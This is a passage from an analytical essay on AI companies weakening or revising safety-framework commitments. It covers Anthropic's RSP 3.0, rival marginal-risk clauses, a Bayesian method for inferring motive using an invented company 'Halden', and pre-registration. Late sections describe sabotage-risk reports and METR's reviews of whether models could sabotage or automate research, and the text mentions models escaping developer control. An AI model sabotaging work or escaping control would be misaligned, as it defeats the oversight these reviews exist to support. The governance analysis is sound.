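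Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and used the exception when needed, but Karnofsky decided against this. He expected that using the exception would cause no public alarm and would teach other companies that they could abandon a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Staff would also have had two conflicting plans, one for meeting the old standards and one for achievable goals. The company would still have been under pressure to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold.

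These are reasonable objections, but the exception had one advantage over version 3.0. Anthropic needed a reason to go below the stricter level of safety. Version 3.0 starts from the lower level, so outsiders who want more protection have to show that rivals are providing it or that Anthropic has a clear lead, and they seldom have the information to do either.

The timing of the revision counts slightly in Anthropic's favour. Karnofsky says he began pushing for it in February 2025, the same month that Google DeepMind (2025) called security for AI models a "collective-action problem" because one company's precautions achieve much less if others do not take them. Anthropic therefore did not invent the problem to suit Claude Opus 4.6, which it released less than three weeks before version 3.0, although that model may have affected when the revision appeared.

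Williams and Freund, whose views are their own, not GovAI's, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to support it on balance. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival with more effective safeguards, if the cost was comparable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they preferred an honest retreat to a promise it would have broken.

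Their point about existing safeguards is correct but limited, because the pause commitment was about safeguards that did not exist yet. Williams and Freund also say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even the commitments it still makes regardless of rivals. They think it could have promised more with little downside, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap work. The lone-pause argument does not explain why Anthropic didn't make promises like that.

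### Clauses that measure a model against its rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a marginal-risk clause, which lets a company judge its model by the risk it adds beyond that of models rivals have already released, though neither company has adopted Anthropic's argument in full. The idea is reasonable in some cases. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, a second model with the same ability may add little risk.

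Under section 4.3 of version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a system at the High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must meet several conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
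- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI has made an acknowledgement. The other conditions depend mostly on OpenAI's judgement and on what it can find out about a competitor. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for "meaningfully". A company with excellent safeguards could lower them greatly and still be more protective than a rival with almost none. OpenAI has not promised to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

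OpenAI may also be able to consider rivals without using this clause. Under section 4.2, its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. If the baseline is high because rivals are careless, the group might accept weaker safeguards without treating this as an adjustment to the requirements. OpenAI would then have no clear duty to announce the decision.

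Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind may compare itself with rivals as part of its ordinary decisions. When deciding whether people could misuse a model too easily, the company may consider the abilities and safeguards of other public models. Its example is that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also judge its security adequate if it at least matches that of similar models elsewhere.

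Under this test, Google DeepMind does not have to rigorously confirm a rival's conduct or announce that the comparison affected its decision. Its security only has to match that of similar models, whereas OpenAI has to do better than the rival. If every developer had poor security, they could all pass by matching one another. Google DeepMind says that some precautions protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection", which resembles Anthropic's reasoning.

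In version 3.0, a model's risk was acceptable "if, for example", it met the listed conditions. Google DeepMind deleted "for example" in version 3.1, a small improvement because the conditions now look like requirements. However, the comparison with rivals is still one way to meet them.

### How small additions become a large risk

Suppose AI creates a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. Five developers each want to release a model that would add half a percentage point. They all have the same rule, which allows a release if it adds no more than half a point to the existing risk.

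| Developer | Yearly risk before release | Yearly risk after release | Increase relative to the existing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.5% | 50% |
| Second | 1.5% | 2.0% | 33% |
| Third | 2.0% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 3.0% | 20% |
| Fifth | 3.0% | 3.5% | 17% |

Every developer passes its own test, and the yearly risk rises from 1 to 3.5 percent. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from about 10 percent to about 30 percent. The fifth developer seems the least to blame, because its model adds the smallest share to a risk that is already large. The first developer can then measure its next model against 3.5 percent and start another round.

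A rule that capped each developer's increase as a percentage of the existing risk would be worse. With a cap of 50 percent, five releases could raise the risk from 1 percent to about 7.6 percent.

These figures assume that each model adds to the risk. If the models are close substitutes, the arithmetic changes but the problem remains. Suppose all five developers sell equally capable models without biology filters. A terrorist needs only one of them, so each developer can truthfully say that filtering its own model would achieve almost nothing. Yet if all five added filters, they would remove most of the danger. A marginal-risk test can therefore be accurate for each company and still lead to a disastrous result for the group.

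Substitution is also a much better excuse for weaker safeguards against misuse than for weaker safeguards against accidents. A model that escapes its developer's control is a separate danger, however many others might escape. Google DeepMind seems to recognise part of this. In version 3.0, it compares its models with rivals' when it considers safeguards against misuse, but not when it considers those for models that could speed up AI research, though it compares security in both cases.

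A limit on the total risk would stop the ratchet. If no developer could release a model that raised the yearly risk above 2 percent, the first two developers could release theirs, and the third would have to add safeguards or wait. But someone would have to estimate the total, and the first two developers would have used up the whole allowance. A fixed baseline would have a similar effect. If the third developer had to count all the risk that AI had added since the yearly risk was 1 percent, it could not treat the first two models as part of the background. OpenAI already uses a fixed baseline for its High threshold in biology, which compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021.

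OpenAI's marginal-risk clause contains only part of what is needed to prevent repeated weakening. It requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it cites, but OpenAI could weaken them again if the rival's got worse. The clause also requires that a change not meaningfully increase overall risk. That would limit the total increase if OpenAI measured from a fixed date, but if it measures from the present each time, it can treat every small increase as too small to be meaningful. A public acknowledgement of each change would at least let outsiders count the changes and object.

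OpenAI has apparently never announced using the clause. When it released Astra, it said its safeguards were sufficient, not that its rivals' were worse. The clause may also change in the rewrite that Constantin reported. Outsiders can learn little from the lack of an announcement by Google DeepMind, because the company could use the comparison in an ordinary release decision without mentioning it. Anthropic apparently never used its old exception before replacing it.

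### What the July 2026 index found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reviewed these changes together in its July 2026 index. It concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally when they approached a dangerous level, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors did. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere.

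The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, gave letter grades for the areas they knew about. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

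The finding about pause pledges did not come from that scoring, since none of the 37 indicators measures whether a company has weakened a promise. The detailed criticisms of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta come from one reviewer's comments, and should carry about as much weight as any one expert's reading of the documents.

The phrase also covers quite different changes. Anthropic removed a promise and explained why. OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold, but also allowed itself to adjust safeguards in response to rivals. Meta gave up its rule against releasing high-risk models. The reviewer also thought that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled pause commitments from earlier versions of its policy. Readers still have to compare the texts to see how much each company weakened its promise.

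The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify companies' statements about themselves and had to assume that official reports were true. Its own views may also affect the results, because one indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A careful company might have refused to sign because it disagreed with the policy. OpenAI's overall grade also appears as C in the table but C+ in the text.

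Despite the criticism of its retreat, Anthropic received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B minus. The reviewers graded what each framework contained that summer, so a company could weaken a good framework considerably and still get the highest grade. The evidence ends before the pauses of August to November 2026, which might have improved the reviewers' opinion of how Anthropic and OpenAI behave. But neither company appears to have restored or strengthened a written promise to pause as a result.

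## Combining the signs into a judgement

Outsiders didn't have to infer that competition played a part in version 3.0, because Anthropic openly cited its rivals. Most companies don't do this, so an assessor has to rely on signs such as a launch around the same time, a hurried review or a thin explanation. Each is weak evidence alone, but several that point the same way can feel like proof. Simple arithmetic helps to show when they come close to proof.

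This arithmetic is about a company's motive, so it cannot show whether a change was justified. It can help a reader decide how far to trust the company's description of evidence it keeps private.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare two explanations. If the odds are 3 to 1 that pressure drove a change and not evidence, pressure is three times as probable, which means 75 percent against 25 if there are no other possibilities. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new sign on the odds:

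- Odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio
- Likelihood ratio = probability of the sign if pressure drove the change ÷ probability of the sign if evidence drove it

A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the change came from pressure, and a ratio below 1 raises the odds that it came from evidence. A sign with a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however suspicious it looks. The assessor still has to choose the starting odds and estimate the probabilities. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* explains that these choices are subjective, although the method for updating the odds is not.

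People often misjudge a sign because they consider it under only one explanation. An English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons after an expert witness put the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers at 1 in 73 million. A court overturned the conviction in 2003. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), Peter Green pointed out that two murders in one family might be even rarer. The jury needed to compare how likely the deaths were under each explanation. Similarly, someone who argues that an honest revision would hardly ever fall in the week of a launch also needs to consider how likely a weakening would be to fall then.

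### A worked case

Suppose Halden is about to launch a model that scores 70 on its biology test. A week before the launch, it raises its biology threshold from 60 to 80, citing a study it has not published. The assessor starts with even odds between a weakened commitment and a justified reassessment, then notices three signs. All the numbers in this example are assumed.

| Sign | Assumed probability if pressure drove the change | Assumed probability if evidence drove it | Ratio |
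|---|---|---|---|
| Halden made the change a week before a launch | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| It skipped its usual month of consultation with outside biologists | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| It explained the change in one sentence | 40% | 20% | 2 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, so the odds that pressure drove the change are 12 to 1, a probability of about 92 percent.

The assessor can multiply the ratios only if the signs are independent, meaning that, with or without pressure, seeing one sign doesn't change how likely the others are. These signs aren't independent, because a launch a week away leaves Halden no time for a month of consultation and little time to write, whatever its motive. The assessor should therefore ask how likely Halden was to skip consultation given that the launch was a week away. Suppose the answer is 72 percent under pressure and 60 percent otherwise, a ratio of 1.2.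 If the short explanation also has a ratio of 1.2 given the other two signs, the odds of pressure are 3 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 4.3 to 1, which is a probability of 81 percent.

Now suppose that Halden also keeps the filter on the new model for three months while outside scientists check its study, and loses its largest customer as a result. A company that raised the threshold to escape the filter would be unlikely to do this. If the probability of Halden doing so is 10 percent under pressure and 40 percent otherwise, the ratio is 1/4.

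| After taking account of | Assumed odds if the signs are independent | Assumed odds if the later signs mostly repeat the first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| The launch | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| The skipped consultation | 6 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| The short explanation | 12 to 1 (92%) | 4.3 to 1 (81%) |
| The filter Halden kept | 3 to 1 (75%) | 1.1 to 1 (52%) |

The assessor ends up fairly suspicious in one column and undecided in the other, based on the same four facts. Correcting for the overlap divides the odds by about 2.8, a larger reduction than ignoring either of the weaker signs would produce. With one more sign of the same kind, the correction would be about 4.6, larger than the effect of any single sign in the case.

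*Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) gives a courtroom example. A DNA match has a likelihood ratio of 100 and an eyewitness identification has a ratio of 5, so their combined ratio is 500 if they are independent. If the witness knew about the match before identifying the suspect, the combined ratio falls to 300. The expert in Sally Clark's case wrongly assumed independence in a cruder way, by squaring the estimated chance of one cot death even though a family's genes and home could affect both children.

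The mistake is common outside courtrooms too. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found in experiments that many people count overlapping information twice. They give the news media as a prime example of a source of such information. Ten articles that repeat one critic's complaint about Halden are roughly one sign. It helps to draw the links between signs before multiplying, as the University of Dundee's *Combining evidence* suggests. Here, that means drawing an arrow from the launch to everything it would explain.

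The judgement also depends on the starting odds. Suppose two assessors agree about the first three signs. If one started out thinking evidence was three times as likely as pressure, they would end at 1.4 to 1 in favour of pressure, or 59 percent. If the other started with the opposite odds, they would end at 93 percent. Assessors should therefore report the starting odds and the combined ratio separately, so that readers can substitute their own starting odds.

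No one can measure most of these probabilities, so an answer of 81 percent is no more exact than the guesses behind it. The method is still useful because the assessor has to write those guesses down, which lets other people dispute them.

### How a court weighed similar signs

Judges infer motives from weak signs without using numbers. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp* (1977), a nonprofit developer wanted to build low- and moderate-income housing in an almost entirely white village near Chicago. The village refused to rezone the land, and the Court had to decide whether race was one of the village's reasons. It considered whom the decision affected, the history behind it, the sequence of events, any departures from normal procedure or usual criteria, and what officials had said at the time.

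The Court found little to suggest a racial motive. The village had reserved the land for single-family houses since 1959, had followed its usual procedure and had held two extra hearings. Officials had never asked the village's planner for an opinion, which the Court thought curious, but the challengers had not shown what part the planner normally played. The Court said it would have been "a far different case" if the village had suddenly changed the zoning when it learned of the developer's plans.

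An assessor needs the same kind of baseline. Halden's skipped consultation is a sign of pressure only if Halden usually consults, and its one-sentence explanation is a sign only if its explanations are usually longer.

### Where assessors go wrong

Zhu found that 75 percent of changes to existing commitments weaken them, but measured the direction of the changes and not their causes, so the finding doesn't justify starting with odds of 3 to 1 that pressure drove a given change. Suppose pressure drives half of all changes and weakens the commitment 90 percent of the time, while evidence drives the rest and weakens it 60 percent of the time. Then 75 percent of all changes weaken the commitment, and pressure is behind 60 percent of those. If pressure instead drove only a tenth of all changes, and evidence-driven changes weakened the commitment 73 percent of the time, about 75 percent of all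 changes would still weaken it, but pressure would be behind only 12 percent of those.

Silence is another weak sign that can look like a strong one. Zhu thinks the main risk of the research is that readers will mistake silence for concealment. On the strict measure, companies failed to properly identify 70 percent of weakenings, but also 52 percent of strengthenings, which they have little reason to hide. If half of all weakenings come from pressure, and evidence-driven weakenings go unidentified as often as strengthenings, then pressure-driven ones must go unidentified 88 percent of the time to give an average of 70. Silence would then be about 1.7 times as likely for a pressure-driven weakening as for an evidence-driven one. On the lenient measure, where the rates are 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings, the same calculation gives a ratio of 1.2. xAI is silent about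 every revision, so its ratio is 1.

Later events can also mislead an assessor judging whether a new threshold was too high. Suppose a threshold that is too high creates a 2 percent chance of disaster each year and a sound one creates a 1 percent chance. A year without a disaster is almost equally likely under either threshold (a ratio of 0.99), so it is almost no evidence that the threshold was sound. Even a disaster would be only twice as likely under the threshold that is too high (a ratio of 2). Later discoveries are more useful when they reveal what the company knew at the time, as the internal documents did in the census case.

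Assessors who rely on the news will see an unrepresentative selection of revisions. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang studied 1,041 companies with targets for cutting emissions by 2020. Eighty-eight missed their targets, and the researchers could find no reported outcome for another 320. The media covered only three of the missed targets and none of the ones that disappeared. The companies had already acknowledged all three failures in their own reports. If journalists treat safety frameworks the same way, companies that admit their retreats will look worse than those that say nothing.

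Some people correct for this kind of selection, but in the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), many formed beliefs as if the information they had not seen did not exist. Before concluding that a company always loosens its rules before a launch, an assessor should list all of its revisions, including the dull ones, and every launch that had no revision before it.

It is safer for assessors to choose which signs to count before they look at a revision. One of the Royal Statistical Society's complaints in the Clark case was that the expert had chosen the family characteristics for his estimate using the same data from which he calculated it. An assessor makes a similar mistake by looking at a revision first and then searching for anything suspicious that happened around the same time. Suppose there are four kinds of suspicious event, such as a launch, a rival's launch,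 a funding round and the loss of a large customer, and each has a 20 percent chance of happening close to an honest revision. If they occur independently, about 59 percent of honest revisions will have at least one such event nearby.

### When both motives were at work

So far the calculation has treated pressure and evidence as the only explanations, and as mutually exclusive. In *Arlington Heights*, the Court observed that official bodies rarely make a decision for a single reason, and the same must be true of companies.

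A sign that seems to favour one explanation over another can make it less likely once a third is considered. Fenton and Neil warn that a likelihood ratio is reliable only if exactly one of the two explanations must be true. Suppose Halden might have acted because of pressure, evidence or a new law, and all three seem equally likely. It publishes its revision in the last week of December, just before both a launch and the date the law takes effect. Suppose the probability of this timing is 30 percent if Halden acted because of pressure, 10 percent if it acted because of evidence and 90 percent if it acted because of the law. The likelihood ratio of pressure to evidence is 3, yet the probability of pressure falls from 33 to 23 percent, because the law explains the timing much better than either.

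Competition and new evidence may both have motivated Halden's change. To separate the two motives, it helps to ask whether Halden would have made the change without its rivals, and whether it would have made it without the new evidence.

| | It would have made the change without the new evidence | It would not have made the change without the new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **It would have made the change without its rivals** | Either motive was enough, or something else drove the change | Evidence drove the change |
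| **It would not have made the change without its rivals** | Pressure drove the change | The change needed both, as when a rival's launch prompts a study and the study supports the change |

Each question has only two possible answers, so an assessor can calculate the odds for each one separately without assuming there was a single motive.

A draft of the revision that predates the rival's launch would suggest that the launch didn't prompt the change. If Halden chose the figure of 80 before its study had finished, the results probably weren't the reason for it. Halden's claim that it loosened its threshold because of good results would also be more credible if it had tightened a threshold after bad results in the past.

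Outsiders will rarely have these documents. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem by shifting the burden of proof. If the challengers had shown that race was one of the village's motives, the village would have had to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. The comparison is loose, because companies may lawfully act for commercial reasons. But the company has the drafts, so once an outsider has good evidence that competition played a part, it is reasonable to ask the company to show that it would have made the change anyway.

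The questions work less well when the new evidence is about rivals, as much of it was for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic probably would not have dropped its pause commitment if it had no rivals, but then most of the new evidence would not have existed either. The odds calculation therefore can't distinguish a weakened commitment from a justified reassessment, and the assessor has to judge Anthropic's argument directly.

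### What each mistake costs

An assessor can condemn an honest revision, or excuse one that a company presented as learning but made to keep up with its rivals.

If critics condemn every weakening, companies will learn to make promises they never need to revise, most easily by writing "may consider" from the start. They may also keep a bad rule on paper and quietly work around it, which is partly why Williams and Freund preferred Anthropic's open retreat.

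If critics excuse every change, a company can make and break promises without consequence. The emissions targets illustrate this. New targets had won companies wide publicity and favourable treatment from rating agencies, but Lu and colleagues found no significant reaction from investors when companies missed them, and no significant damage to their environmental scores. That gives companies an incentive to promise a lot. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, treats Anthropic's abandonment of earlier commitments as a matter of trust. People who saw a company abandon one promise will discount the next, even if the company means it.

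The weight each mistake deserves depends partly on what the framework is for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish frameworks that help a company learn to manage risk from those that let outsiders hold it to account, and conclude that current ones are better suited to learning. Revising a working document is normal, but the same edit is more serious if a regulator, customer or employee was relying on the text.

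How sure an assessor should be also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. To minimise the expected harm, an assessor should condemn a revision only if the probability that it was dishonest exceeds the harm of condemning an honest revision divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of excusing a dishonest one. If condemning an honest revision is twice as bad as excusing a dishonest one, that threshold is two thirds. If Halden has presented its change as learning, an 81 percent probability of dishonesty would therefore justify condemning it, but 52 percent would not. A journalist who only wants to ask Halden a question can act on a much lower probability, because a mistaken question does little harm, while a regulator considering a fine should require a much higher one. An assessor can also leave the verdict open and name the document that would settle it.

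### A form for the assessor

The form below assesses the text, the justification and the motive separately, so that a strong finding on one does not influence the others. The assessor should fill in the last line before publishing and be willing to act on it. Zhu, for example, keeps a public list of errors and promises to correct any label that a company shows to be wrong. The right-hand column continues the invented case with the same assumed numbers.

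| Item | Halden |
|---|---|
| Old and new wording, with dates | The filter applies from a score of 60; now from 80, changed a week before launch |
| Does the new text bind less? | Yes, for models scoring 60 to 79 |
| Reason the company gave | A study found that models scoring below 80 give little real help |
| Did the evidence available that day support this change? | Cannot tell, because Halden has not published the study |
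| Starting odds that pressure drove the change | 1 to 1 |
| Signs chosen beforehand, with ratios | Launch 3, skipped consultation 1.2, short explanation 1.2, filter kept at a cost 1/4 |
| Which signs overlap? | The launch explains most of the skipped consultation and the short explanation |
| Resulting odds, and the range under other starting odds | 1.1 to 1, or 52%; from 26% to 76% if the starting odds are 1 to 3 or 3 to 1 |
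| Would Halden have made the change without its rivals? | Unknown; no dated drafts |
| Would it have made the change without the new evidence? | Unknown; no date for the end of the study |
| Verdict | A weakening; justification unproven; motive unclear |
| What would change the verdict | On justification, the outside scientists' findings. On motive, a draft older than the launch plan, or a message in which sales staff asked for 80 |

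## What companies could publish in advance

Much of the guesswork about Halden's threshold exists because outsiders learn what evidence the company considers decisive only when it announces its decision. Medical researchers dealt with a similar problem in clinical trials through pre-registration. Before anyone knows the results, they publish how they will measure them and what will follow from them.

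### What medicine learned

A trial of a heart drug could measure twenty outcomes, including deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Even if the drug does nothing, each outcome has a 5 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Researchers who choose their main outcome afterwards can often report that a useless drug worked. The United States and many other countries now require researchers to list their outcomes in a public, dated register at the start of the trial, so anyone can see if they change them later.

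Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested how well specifying outcomes in advance works in medical trials. For all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, they compared the outcomes in the paper with those in the protocol or register entry from before the trial. They counted openly declared changes as correct reporting, because there are often good reasons to change an outcome.

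The researchers who ran the 67 trials had promised to report 915 outcomes but left out 386 of them, including 19 of the 97 primary outcomes, the ones a trial mainly sets out to measure. They also added 365 outcomes to their papers without saying these were new. Only nine trials needed no correction.

The team wrote to the journals about the other 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs online, while *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. All five were listed as endorsing a standard that requires researchers to declare such changes, though the *New England Journal* denied ever having required it. Its editors said any interested reader could compare the documents, which had taken the team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* and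 the *New England Journal* also cited lack of space, although the papers reported an average of five undeclared new outcomes each. The *Annals* editors objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", but the standard allows any change that researchers disclose.

The study did not measure how often a switch changed a trial's conclusion. According to a review that Goldacre and colleagues cite, eight earlier studies found that switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials. The registers made it possible to detect the switches, but journal readers learned of them only if someone compared the paper with the register entry and an editor agreed to print the comparison.

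### A model entry

An AI company could likewise register the conditions for changing its framework. It would state which findings would make it raise a threshold or drop a risk category, which test it will use, who will judge the result and how much notice it will give. Halden should register its conditions while its best model scores 30 on the biology exam, before anyone knows which rule will suit the company.

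| Item | Halden's entry for its biology threshold |
|---|---|
| Current rule | Any model that scores 60 or more needs the filter |
| Deciding test | A randomised laboratory trial with 600 beginners. Half use Halden's strongest model, without its filter, and the internet. Half use only the internet |
| Finding that would raise the threshold | The model increases the success rate by less than 10 percentage points, even at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval |
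| How far it could rise | To one point above the tested model's score |
| Finding that would lower it | A model scoring below 60 increases the success rate by 10 points or more, on the best estimate |
| Any other result | The threshold stays at 60 |
| Finding that would drop the category | Evidence that something other than knowledge, such as an unobtainable material, would stop beginners however good the model was. A failure by current models is not enough |
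| Judges | Three outside biologists, named in the entry, with no financial interest in Halden. Each publishes a vote and reasons |
| Notice | 60 days between the verdict and any loosening. Tightening takes effect at once |
| Expiry | The threshold returns to 60 after a year unless Halden repeats the trial |
| Departures | Halden may depart from this entry if it says so and explains why beside the entry |

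The confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the results. Using it prevents Halden from relying on a study too small to detect an effect. Suppose 20 percent of beginners succeed with only the internet. If the model gives no help, a trial with 300 people in each group would meet the condition for raising the threshold about 86 percent of the time. If the model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, the trial would wrongly meet the condition about one time in forty. With only ten people in each group and two successes in both, the interval would run from about −35 to +35 points, so the threshold would stay where it was.

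A trial this size would be expensive because it needs about four times as many people as the 2026 trial of beginners by Hong and colleagues. Halden could halve the trial's size if it only had to rule out an increase of 15 points, from 20 to 35 percent. But it would have to publish that choice, and biologists could object long before a launch depended on it.

The rule for tightening is deliberately easier to meet than the rule for loosening, because Halden would lose customers if it tightened by mistake, but people could die if it loosened by mistake. Under this entry, Halden could not have raised its threshold to 80 one week before launching a model that scored 70. It could have raised the threshold to 71 at most, and not until two months after the judges' verdict.

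### Who has tried something like this

No AI company appears to have published in advance what findings would make it loosen its safety framework. OpenAI came fairly close in 2024, when it set the thresholds for GPT-4o's persuasion tests before seeing the results. But those thresholds covered only how it would rate the model, and it had not said what would make it stop tracking persuasion. It stopped eight months later, using criteria it published the same day.

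xAI's honesty threshold was precise, but the company still disputed whether it applied to a coding model. An entry therefore needs to say which models it covers and name someone outside the company to settle disputes.

Anthropic has a partial rule for revising its Frontier Safety Roadmap, its list of public safety goals. The company says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it, and it keeps past Roadmaps online so readers can compare them. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of the policy itself on or before the day it takes effect, so there could be no advance notice of a change.

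Researchers have mostly proposed registering tests and experiments, not the conditions for revising a policy. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI tests, includes a question on whether the designers published a dated plan, with their criteria for choosing and excluding tasks, before they finished building the test. *PREP-Eval v1.0* sets out a staged procedure in which any effect of the analysis on the test's goals must be visible. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* suggests linking a register to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the results.

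*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) is closer to what a safety framework needs. It proposes gates that can block an AI system's release and registers in advance how to test them, so that nobody can adjust the thresholds to fit the outcome. It has no results yet. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an online post, recommends that companies turn each threshold into a test score, though it acknowledges that this is hard.

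Other proposals would have a public body keep the register. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have companies notify the government of large training runs and, in time, submit a risk assessment beforehand, probably including their testing plans. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would require high-risk organisations to register research plans with an authority that checks for forbidden work. The paper concedes that the effects of research are hard to predict. An authority would have less trouble with Halden's entry, because it would only need to check whether Halden had followed it.

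### Listing every change

Registration helps only with changes that a company foresaw. For other changes, outsiders depend on what the company publishes when it makes them. Zhu proposes legally requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it loosens or tightens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Halden's list might contain the line "Biology threshold: 60 to 80, loosened".

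A redline alone does not seem enough to satisfy this duty, though Zhu thinks it would do so automatically. In the one redline Zhu checked in full, the markings did not show the direction of two of the five material changes. It would be better to require both a list and a redline, since changes can be left out of a list or be hard to notice in a redline.

The list would also help auditors, who check a company's conduct against the current text of its commitments. Without a record of changes, they treat a commitment that was weakened without notice as the normal standard.

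### Publishing the evidence

A list of changes doesn't show whether they were right, so the company also needs to release the evidence it relied on. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that leading companies rarely tested models both with and without their safeguards, and often reported results too vaguely to be useful. Both scores matter when a company revises its framework. If Halden's model scores 70 without the filter and 15 with it, readers can use the 70 to judge whether the model is dangerous enough to need a filter, and the 15 to judge whether the filter works. If Halden published only the 15, readers might think the model had never been near the threshold.

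Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how useful such evidence can be. In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from models that can "significantly help" dangerous groups to models that can replace scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic said in the report that its models may significantly help such groups but do not meet the new threshold. This suggests the change affected existing models, which readers could not have learned from the two policy versions alone.

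### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in letting outsiders examine its reasoning. Its current policy requires an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the company's AI research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review.

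The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers, who receive the report with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment publicly on its evidence, reasoning and redactions. They may publish anything except confidential information. But Anthropic can send them the report up to a week after sending it to its board and the Trust, so their comments may arrive after the company has acted.

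Williams and Freund think the conditions for a compulsory review are very narrow. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it announced in November that it had met the threshold, which may soon make a review compulsory. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one next time.

Anthropic has voluntarily arranged several reviews. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic published two reviews alongside it, an internal one by two other employees and an outside one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The next spring, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, including a revised version that Anthropic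 sent during the review.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its tests had become too easy for the model. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

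Five of the 16 employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never answered the question directly, though, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR had seen summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard. But it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, and that nobody had questioned the employees whose first answers were reassuring.

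METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of its own tests and the model's months of public use. Its main finding was that Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence for that conclusion, which a reader would miss by checking only whether METR agreed with the company.

Anthropic could have prevented much of this by publishing its plan in advance, including the question, the possible answers, the number of people it would ask and how it would treat missing or changed answers. But outsiders would still have needed a review to learn that one answer was missing.

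METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto publication of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. If companies can veto reviews, the ones that get published may be more flattering than the ones that don't. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details.

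### Publishing disagreement

Bowman and colleagues' report is a useful precedent because Anthropic published what its own reviewers thought. A company revising its framework could likewise publish the strongest internal case against the revision. In 2023, OpenAI required internal summaries of the evidence for and against a change, which would have served this purpose if OpenAI had published them.

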